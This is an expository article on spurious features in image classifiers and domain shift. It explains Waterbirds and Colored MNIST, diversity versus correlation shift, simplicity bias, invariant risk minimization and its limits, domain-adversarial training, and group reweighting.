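# Removing spurious features from deep networks, and how it relates to domain shift

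## What spurious features are and where they sit in domain shift

A spurious feature is a property of an input that correlates with the correct answer in a model's training data, but that nobody wants the model to rely on. This correlation can change. The standard example is a neural network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most pictures of ducks and gulls contain water, so the network can classify many birds correctly from the background alone. Such a network will often label a duck in a forest "landbird". Spurious features can do more harm in medicine. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens in X-rays from particular hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

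The duck in the forest is also an example of domain shift, the problem of using a model on data unlike the data it learned from. Research on spurious features and research on domain shift are easy to confuse because they share many datasets and methods, but they have different aims.

### Domains and the textbook kinds of shift

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a single hospital, camera or website. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one people use it on. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different one are out-of-distribution.

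Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its label. Each domain has a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which factors as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a wildlife service installs new cameras that take darker pictures, but the correct label for a given picture doesn't change. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a clinic sees more pneumonia in winter although an infected lung looks the same all year. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, as when an email service decides to count newsletters as spam and relabels messages it used to let through.

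A change of background does not fit neatly into any of these. If $x$ is the whole picture, the change counts as covariate shift, because the background doesn't affect whether the bird is a waterbird and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. If $x$ is only the background, the same change is concept shift, because water no longer predicts "waterbird" as well as it did. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the difference between the training and test images of the standard bird dataset as probably both covariate and label shift.

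Looking at features one by one gives a sharper definition. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, split the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$, such that

$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

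The first part contains the core features (here, the bird), and the second contains the spurious features (here, the scenery). This definition depends on both the training and test distributions, so nobody can strictly apply it before knowing where the model will be used.

The two main responses to domain shift differ in how much the developer knows about the target domain. In domain adaptation, the developer has data from the target domain, usually without labels, and fits the model to them. A hospital that buys another hospital's model might do this with its own unlabelled scans. In domain generalization, the developer trains on one or more domains and has no data from the target. Jiang and colleagues treat domain generalization as the wider goal and spurious correlations as a threat to it. Most work on spurious features also lacks target data, so developers must rely on several training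 domains, extra labels or a person's judgment to identify which features to distrust.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the Waterbirds data

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given $n$ labelled examples, it looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. No term in this sum depends on how the network reaches its answer. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the point with birds: the network gets pictures and labels, and no information about what defines a waterbird. Any property that brings the loss down will do.

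Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study exactly this. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl became "waterbirds" and every other species became a "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set about 95% of each class stands on the matching background. The counts, as *ExMap* (2024) lists them, are these:

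| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group, made up of all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Papers such as *Just Train Twice* (2021) call the two large cells majority groups and the two small ones minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any one group.

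Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels a picture "waterbird" whenever it shows water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures right, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 184 landbirds over water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets, so the classifier's accuracy on those sets is 50%.

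ERM barely penalizes this behaviour, because the average loss weights the loss on each of the four groups by its share of the data: 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land. Learning to recognize all 56 waterbirds on land would raise training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

Real networks do better than the background reader, but not by as much as their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it classified every training picture correctly, including those in minority groups. On test pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates accuracy on new data with the same imbalance. The network had fitted the minority pictures in the training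 set without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

The Waterbirds dataset is artificial, but correlations like the one it contains also arise in ordinary data, in two ways. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation world-induced when it exists in the world, as waterbirds really do spend their time near water, and sampling-induced when it comes from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature. Researchers disagree about when to call a feature spurious, since the background would be the core feature if the task were to sort pictures by habitat.

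### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The textbook kinds of shift do not isolate what goes wrong in Waterbirds. A later division does. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, start from the features that do not determine the label and ask how they differ between a training distribution $p$ and a test distribution $q$. Some values $z$ of these features occur in only one of the two, and these form the set $\mathcal{S}$. The values that occur in both form the set $\mathcal{T}$. Diversity shift measures the first set and correlation shift the second:

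$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Diversity shift is large when test inputs have properties absent from the training data. Correlation shift is large when the properties do appear in training but go with different labels at test time. The square root gives rare feature values little weight.

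We can apply the formulas to the bird example if we treat the background as the only such feature, replace the integrals with sums, and give the two classes equal weight, because the definition assumes that label proportions do not change. Each background then appears in half of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. Waterbirds make up 95% of the water pictures in training and 50% in testing, so the inner sum is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 for each background. Correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45, and diversity shift is zero. If the test set reversed the pairing, with 95% of waterbirds on land, correlation shift would double to 0.90. If every test bird stood in a desert, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift 0, because no background would occur in both sets.

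For real images nobody knows the feature $z$ in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it. They train a network to tell which of the two distributions an example came from, treat its internal representation as $z$, and fit smooth densities to the result. Some of their estimates:

| Dataset | What differs between the domains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 |
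| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Which colour goes with which digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | How hair colour goes with gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Which settings go with animals and which with vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Hardly anything visible, compared with ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

New drawing styles and new cameras fall at one end. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, falls at the other because the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. The exact estimates deserve some suspicion, though the ordering of datasets is more believable. The estimate for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, was 1.07 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1, and changing the network that extracts the features raised one PACS estimate to 2.68.

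Training methods also rank differently on the two kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 methods meant to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. Three ranked above ERM on the datasets with diversity shift but below it on those with correlation shift, and two others did the opposite. No method beat ERM on both. Most of the margins were small, and the large gains came only on Colored MNIST, so the results are better evidence that the two problems differ than that anyone had solved either.

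Researchers still use the split. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) applies it to tabular data instead of images, and treats diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses finer categories, distinguishing spurious correlation from unequal class sizes, unequal frequencies of an attribute such as background, and attributes that are entirely missing from training. The last is a small-scale form of diversity shift.

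One dataset can contain several shifts at once. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) scores training data on three scales, each measured against a test set with equal groups and each equal to 0.5 when there is no shift. The Waterbirds counts give about 0.95 for spurious correlation, 0.77 for label shift (the share of landbirds) and 0.74 for covariate shift (the share of land backgrounds). The two shifts of OoD-Bench, correlation and diversity, can also be set separately in an experiment. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) creates correlation shift by adding a coloured square to every training image, matched to the class in a chosen percentage of cases. It creates diversity shift by holding back subclasses, for example training on roses and poppies and testing on tulips.

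### Robustness in general and independence from a feature

A generally robust model stays accurate under many changes of domain. One can test this by counting its errors on labelled data from other domains. Avoiding a spurious feature instead requires that the prediction not depend on that feature, so it should stay the same when only that feature changes. To test this, one can paste the same bird onto another background and compare the model's two predictions.

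Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use a statistical form of the second test. They replace a feature in every example with a value drawn at random from the dataset, which cuts its link to the label, and measure accuracy again. A model that ignores the feature scores what it scored before. The background reader, tested this way on the Waterbirds training set, would drop from 95.0% to about 63%. (It stays above 50% because most of the birds are landbirds and most of the backgrounds are land.)

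A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model that classifies birds by their background is deployed with new cameras, in new countries and in bad weather, but waterbirds still keep to the water as they did in training. Its accuracy will hold up as long as it can still recognize water. It would count as robust across these domains, even though every prediction relies on the background instead of the bird. This case is plausible because models that are more accurate in-distribution are often also more accurate out-of-distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

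Conversely, a network can be free of the spurious feature and still not be robust. One that relies only on the bird but was trained on daylight photographs may fail on pencil sketches or infrared pictures taken at night, even though changing the background never alters its answer. Independence from the background is also useful only if the model is accurate. A model that answers "landbird" to everything is completely independent of the background and scores 76.8% on the training data, but it never identifies a waterbird.

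Worst-group accuracy lies between the two tests. It measures accuracy, but on groups chosen so that relying on one named feature will cause errors. A low score does not prove that the feature caused the errors. Waterbirds on land, for example, also belong to the rarer class, and a network trained on just 56 of them might do badly because it saw too few examples. A high score shows that the model still performs well when the feature's usual link to the label breaks, but not that the model ignores the feature.

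Much of the confusion between the two aims comes from the datasets. In many domain-generalization datasets, the style of a domain does not correlate with the class. PACS has dogs and horses among both its photographs and its sketches, so knowing that a picture is a sketch barely helps in guessing the animal, and a network can discard style with almost no loss on the training data. In spurious-correlation datasets, the style, or whatever feature takes its place, does correlate with the class. In Ye and colleagues' version of NICO, the first training domain has 400 animals in forests and 10 on snow, with the numbers reversed for vehicles. A network that ignores the setting loses a cue that is right nearly 98% of the time in that domain. The test set has 90 animals on snow and 10 in forests.

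Success on PACS is weak evidence that a method will work on Waterbirds. A method can score well on PACS by handling unfamiliar styles, without ever being tested on data where a feature other than the core one also predicts the label.

### Why training favours simple features

ERM allows a network to use the background, but it does not by itself explain why networks rely on it so readily when the bird is also in the picture. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training (which adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss) to find simple rules before complicated ones.

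Shah and colleagues defined a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. They then built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one, each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference. On some synthetic data, networks still relied on the simple feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the complex one. These datasets are stylized, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the findings extend to natural images.

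Waterbirds shows a milder form of the same thing. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, fed a network the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone at intervals during training. Its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird. For a simplified model they also prove when this happens. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ the share of examples in majority groups. The network learns the spurious feature first if

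$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

If 95% of examples are in majority groups, the background needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird for the condition to hold. The condition can never hold with balanced groups, because the left side is then zero. When it does hold, the expected loss on minority examples early in training is higher than the loss from random guessing.

This fits an older result from Sagawa and colleagues. When they stopped ERM after one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the scores of a classifier that uses only the background. Worst-group accuracy reached 60.0% only with long training.

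Researchers agree less on the mechanism. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews two candidates. One is gradient starvation, in which little loss remains to drive the learning of other features once a simple feature fits most examples. The other is that simple solutions fill far more of parameter space, so even search methods without gradients tend to find them.

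The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a compressor that pays once to describe its rule and then again for each example the rule predicts poorly. If a rule costs $L$ bits to state and $D$ extra bits per example, its total cost over $N$ examples is $L + ND$. A background rule has a small $L$ and a bird rule a small $D$, which means that the bird rule becomes the cheaper one once

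$$N > \frac{L_{\text{bird}} - L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}} - D_{\text{bird}}}.$$

More data therefore helps against a crude shortcut. It can also hurt, because with enough examples it becomes useful to learn intricate cues specific to the training domains. Networks trained on coloured digits with added watermarks switched features in the order expected from this account.

The bias does not always favour the wrong feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on images of digits, each with one pixel whose position revealed the class. Ordinary gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, while Muon, a newer optimizer, learns features at roughly the same pace. On images without the pixel, gradient descent was more accurate if the training pixel had been faint, because it had mostly learned the digit, and Muon was more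 accurate if the pixel had been bright.

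## The view that a model should use only what holds in every domain

ERM pools all the training data. Developers usually also shuffle the examples, which discards the record of which camera, hospital or country each one came from. On one view of domain shift, the problem begins with this loss of information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In the first country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second, 90% do. In the pooled data, grass is a good sign of a cow. Keeping the two sets separate lets the developer see that the link between grass and cows varies by country, while the animal's shape indicates a cow equally well in both. A predictor based on shape should therefore work in a third country, even if the cows there are on a beach.

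Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove a formal version of this intuition. They assume that core factors $x^c$ and other factors $x^s$ together produce the image, that the label depends on $x^c$ alone, and that only the joint distribution of $x^c$ and $x^s$ changes between domains. Under these assumptions, a model whose predictions do not change when only $x^s$ changes, and whose loss on the training domain is as low as possible, is also optimal in every new domain whose core factors all occurred in training.

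The theorem applies whether the backgrounds in the new domain are rare in training, paired with the wrong birds, or entirely new. It also implies that if a model fits its training domain as well as possible and still falls short on familiar birds in a new place, it must have responded to something other than the birds. This is the best argument for treating spurious features as the central cause of failure under domain shift, but it doesn't extend to unfamiliar species or to a change in how people assign labels.

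### From causes to stable predictors

The idea comes from causal statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes stays the same however we change the rest of the system, as long as we don't intervene on the target itself, whereas this stability isn't guaranteed for other predictors.

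An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the difference. Let $x_1$ be a cause of $y$, and $x_2$ an effect of $y$:

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Two domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best linear predictors of $y$ have these coefficients:

| Inputs used | Domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
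|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause is the same in both domains. ERM would still put most of its weight on the effect, $x_2$, because it tracks $y$ more closely than the cause does. That predictor's error is enormous in a new domain where something sets $x_2$ to a million.

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, turns this into a search over every subset of the input variables. For each subset, it fits a regression in each domain and tests whether the leftover errors have the same distribution everywhere. It then reports the variables that all the passing subsets share. With a probability that the user sets, every reported variable is a direct cause. The method is cautious and reports no variables if the domains do not differ, because even the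 empty subset then passes. In gene-knockout data, the activity of one yeast gene varied more under intervention than in ordinary conditions, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for a second gene. The second gene therefore remained a plausible cause.

None of this transfers directly to photographs. A pixel doesn't cause anything we care about, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million. The test on errors is also stricter than prediction requires. In the example above, it would reject even $x_1$, because the noise in $y$ differs between the domains.

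*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) extends the observed-variable version to nonlinear relationships. It proves that, under stated conditions on the domains, the subsets of variables that pass are exactly those containing every direct cause of the target and none of its effects, direct or indirect. Usually several subsets pass, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. The result has a finite-sample guarantee, but it still needs variables that somebody has already measured and named.

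### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version for deep networks, where the useful variables have to come out of the pixels. Their method, invariant risk minimization or IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ on top of which one and the same head $w$ is the best possible head in every training domain. Write $R^e$ for the average loss in domain $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

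The outer level of the optimization is a search for a representation and head with low total loss. The inner level holds the representation fixed and requires the shared head to be among the best heads for each domain separately. For the usual losses, this means that examples with a given representation have the same average label in every domain. The condition fails if $\Phi$ encodes grass, because grass makes a cow more likely in one country than in the other.

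Solving the inner problem at every training step would be far too slow. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and reduces the head to a single number that stays at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures how the loss in domain $e$ would change if we scaled all the predictions up or down a little. If it is zero, $w = 1$ is the best scale for that domain, because the usual losses are convex in $w$. If it is zero in every domain, the same head is optimal in all of them, at least among heads that only rescale. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to bring the gradients closer to zero.

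### Colored MNIST

The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1, and then a random 25% of the labels flip. Colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A model that identifies every digit correctly is right 75% of the time in all three domains. A model that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test domain.

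We can work out the penalty by hand if we code label, digit class and colour as +1 or −1 and use half the squared error as the loss. A predictor that outputs $c$ times the colour has gradient $c(c - 0.6)$ in the first training domain and $c(c - 0.8)$ in the second. Both are zero only if $c = 0$, which means the predictor ignores colour. A predictor that outputs $c$ times the digit class has gradient $c(c - 0.5)$ in both domains, so $c = 0.5$ satisfies the condition in both. If we consider only these two predictors, the ten-point difference between the domains is enough to rule out colour.

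The trained networks came fairly close to this. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs, apart from the last row, which is a theoretical ceiling:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM closes most of the gap even though no one specifies in advance that colour is the spurious feature. But it isn't fully invariant, since its accuracy still drops by about four points in the test domain, while the greyscale model's accuracy barely changes.

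Avoiding colour lowers accuracy in the training domains, by design. Colour depends on the label after any flips, so it carries information about the label that the digit lacks. A model therefore cannot reach the lowest possible training loss without using colour. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not apply here, because in their setting a model that extracts the core factors perfectly gains nothing from the spurious ones.

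### Hiding the domain is a different aim

An older family of methods also compares domains, but aims to make them indistinguishable. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) attaches two classifiers to one representation. The first predicts the label, and the second predicts which domain the example came from. Both classifiers are trained to be accurate, while the layers that compute the representation are trained to make the label classifier more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. A "gradient reversal" layer makes this possible by passing the representation forward unchanged and multiplying the domain classifier's gradient by a negative number on the way back. If training succeeds, the representation can still be used to predict the label but no longer the domain.

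Ganin and colleagues designed domain-adversarial training for domain adaptation, with labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target. They based it on an upper bound on the target error. The bound is roughly the sum of the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. Training reduces the first two terms. Researchers later applied the method to domain generalization by learning features that make the training domains hard to tell apart.

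IRM requires the label to have the same distribution across domains given the representation, $p(y \mid \Phi(x))$, or at least the same average. Domain-adversarial training requires the representation itself to have the same distribution, $p(\Phi(x))$. A representation can meet the second condition without meeting the first, as Colored MNIST shows. With balanced classes, half of the images are red in both training domains, so colour alone does not reveal the domain, and neither does the digit alone. Only the combination does, because digit class and colour agree in 65% of the images in one domain and 70% in the other. A network that must hide the domain can therefore drop either one. Colour predicts the training labels better, so in theory the network should keep the colour and drop the digit.

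The method can also discard good features. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two domains that differ only in class frequency, with 50% of examples positive in the source and 90% in the target. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, the model must predict positive equally often in both. A model that predicts positive half the time, as is correct in the source, can be right on at most 60% of the target examples. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the maximum as 20%, but it is 60% for the frequencies they use.) Ordinary training on the source would have transferred well. A variant that matches representations separately within each class avoids this problem and could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but it fails if the mix of digits within a class changes between domains.

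Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested how much invariance of this sort matters. They split a model's error on unseen domains into four parts:

- failure to fit the training domains,
- representations of the unseen domains in which no head could separate the classes,
- representations that are separable in each set of domains but not by any one head for training and unseen domains together,
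- a head that fits the training domains when a better shared head exists.

On a custom version of Colored MNIST, in which every domain gives each digit a new random colour, all the methods and ERM made the training domains indistinguishable. The unseen domains remained distinguishable, and the error on them was usually above 80%. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between representation and domain, reached invariance across all domains at the right setting, and its error fell to 9%.

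By contrast, how well a classifier could tell hospitals apart had no correlation with the error on unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue slides. Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network that had learned from unlabelled everyday photographs and trained only a head on top. The hospitals were still clearly distinguishable in its representation, yet the error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, but it does support their conclusion that domain-invariant representations are not necessary for success in new domains. They are not sufficient either, because the positive examples of one domain can have the same representation as the negative examples of another.

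### How far the guarantee reaches

Those results are evidence against removing domain information from a model's features. They don't apply to IRM, which is designed to find features whose relationship to the label is stable across domains. But IRM has other problems, the first being that the penalty used in practice only approximates the full objective.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. With the original settings, the IRM penalty leads to the right answer. They then made the digit the stronger signal, right 90% of the time, with colour right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. In this version, a predictor can have zero penalty in both domains and still use colour. It outputs 0.96 when digit and colour both point to the positive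 class, and 0.29 when the colour disagrees. In a test domain where colour is right 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a truly invariant predictor. All three make the same yes-or-no decisions, so its higher loss comes from misplaced confidence rather than lower accuracy.

This happens because the penalty measures only whether rescaling the predictor would help. That gives one equation per domain, so a predictor with two free numbers can satisfy the equations for two domains without being invariant. Adding domains of the same type does not help, because the equation is linear in how often colour is wrong, and a predictor that satisfies it in two domains therefore satisfies it in all of them.

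In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze the full objective, assuming unlimited data from each domain. In their model, the label shifts the average of some core features by the same amount in every domain, and the average of $d_e$ spurious features by an amount that depends on the domain. When the picture is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training domains.

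IRM can fail to remove spurious features even when there are only two. Suppose that, with equal noise, the label shifts them by 1 and 3 in the first training domain and by 3 and 1 in the second. Each feature is unstable, but their sum shifts by 4 in both domains, so IRM cannot distinguish it from a core feature. The objective favours using the sum because doing so also lowers the training loss. In a new domain with shifts of −2 and −2, the sum shifts by −4, so its relationship with the label is reversed. A third training domain with shifts of 2 and 3 would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it would shift by 5 there.

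By this count Colored MNIST is an easy case, with two training domains and a single spurious feature. Photographs may contain hundreds of unstable features, while PACS has only four domains. Arjovsky and colleagues had called their own linear theorem pessimistic about the number of domains needed, and noted that two were often enough in experiments. They also said they could not prove a nonlinear version.

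For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant but isn't. They place a ball around the typical spurious features of each training domain. The predictor uses only the core features inside these balls and, like ERM, uses all features outside them. With 100 spurious dimensions and balls of moderate size, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside, so the penalty is close to zero. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, accuracy drops almost to zero.

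This proves only that such a predictor exists. The construction is contrived, and gradient descent might never find it. The result still removes the guarantee, because a low penalty on the training domains is little evidence of how a predictor will behave in a domain unlike any of them, which is the case IRM was meant for. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that several of IRM's successors fail in the same way, including V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains.

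### Label noise and real data

Results on ordinary datasets have also been disappointing, and on the DomainBed benchmark no method was clearly better than ERM. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) offer an explanation for why IRM does so well on Colored MNIST and not elsewhere, starting from the fact that 25% of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped.

They study a linear classifier with enough spare capacity to memorize individual examples. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Using the spurious feature takes small weights, but the classifier must then memorize the exceptions. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the $n$ training examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels. With high probability the spurious solution has the smaller weights overall if

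$$\|w^{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w^{\text{spur}}\|^2 \ \geq\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where the left side is the extra weight that the core features require and $C$ is the cost of memorizing one example. The rest of the right side counts how many more examples a classifier must memorize if it relies on the spurious feature. Take 1,000 examples with $\gamma = 0.95$. Without label noise, the core rule has no exceptions and the spurious rule has 50. If a quarter of the labels flip, the core rule has 250 exceptions and the spurious rule 275. The advantage of the core rule falls from 50 examples to 25, so ERM is more likely to settle on the spurious feature.

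IRM's penalty has the side effect of making flipped labels hard to memorize, because it reverses the direction of the update once the network becomes very confident about a training example. In Qiao and Low's experiments on Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive when there was almost no label noise and fell behind IRM and V-REx as the noise increased.

The advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low tested the methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. They gave every method the four groups as domains, ERM included, which is why ERM does so much better here than in the results of Sagawa and colleagues. They also made a harder version of each dataset, marked with a plus, with only two domains that differ slightly in the strength of the correlation. Worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

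| Dataset | ERM, clean labels | IRM, clean labels | ERM, 10% flipped | IRM, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 87.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| CelebA | 88.1 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 59.3 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 62.4 |

With flipped labels, IRM did worse than ERM on all four versions. V-REx did best on the two harder versions, so comparing domains sometimes helps, but no method was consistently best. On PACS and three other datasets with new styles or locations, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM.

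Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Their networks had already learned good features from other images and needed little further training, which gave them less opportunity to memorize. Gender may be no easier for a network to learn than hair colour, whereas colour in Colored MNIST is trivially easy. The domains may also be too alike. The strength of the spurious correlation differs by ten percentage points between the training domains in Colored MNIST, but by only a few in the two-domain versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

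### Choosing the domains

The last explanation is the most damaging, because the method depends entirely on differences between domains. It also suggests a remedy, which several papers from 2026 pursue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats IRM in large networks as one bias among many, and says its success depends on whether the chosen domains are enough to identify the invariant predictor. If a spurious feature does not vary across those domains, it looks invariant too. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends invariance on philosophical grounds but calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified", because developers see only some of the possible domains and a limited number of examples from each.

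Some researchers now construct the domains themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification, using training sets built so that the strength of each shortcut varies. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) build sets of reasoning problems that share a logical structure, because existing datasets aren't divided that way.

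Constructed domains can provide the required variety, which natural ones often lack, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result applies however the training domains were produced. IRM was attractive because it could find an unknown spurious feature by comparing domains, but to vary a shortcut's strength between training sets, the developer must already know what the shortcut is.

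## The view that the fix is balance between groups

A developer who already knows the shortcut can use that knowledge more directly than by constructing domains. In Waterbirds, the 240 training pictures with a bird on the wrong background are the only evidence against classifying birds by background, and ERM gives them 5% of the total weight. On this view, the network relies on the background because so few examples contradict it, and the remedy is to give those examples more weight.

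If each of the four groups gets a quarter of the weight, a classifier that uses only the background is right on half of the weight instead of 95%, which is no better than guessing. The background no longer carries any information about the label, while the bird is as informative as before. Balancing the groups works on a single dataset, as long as somebody knows, or can guess well, which group each example belongs to. Jiang and colleagues call this line of work group robustness and list it separately from domain generalization.

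### Equal weight for every group

Group reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that depends on the size of its group. With four groups and $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, the weight is

$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g}.$$

On Waterbirds, this gives a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56) ≈ 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) ≈ 0.34 for a landbird on land. The other two weights are 6.5 for a landbird on water and 1.13 for a waterbird on water. One waterbird on land therefore counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

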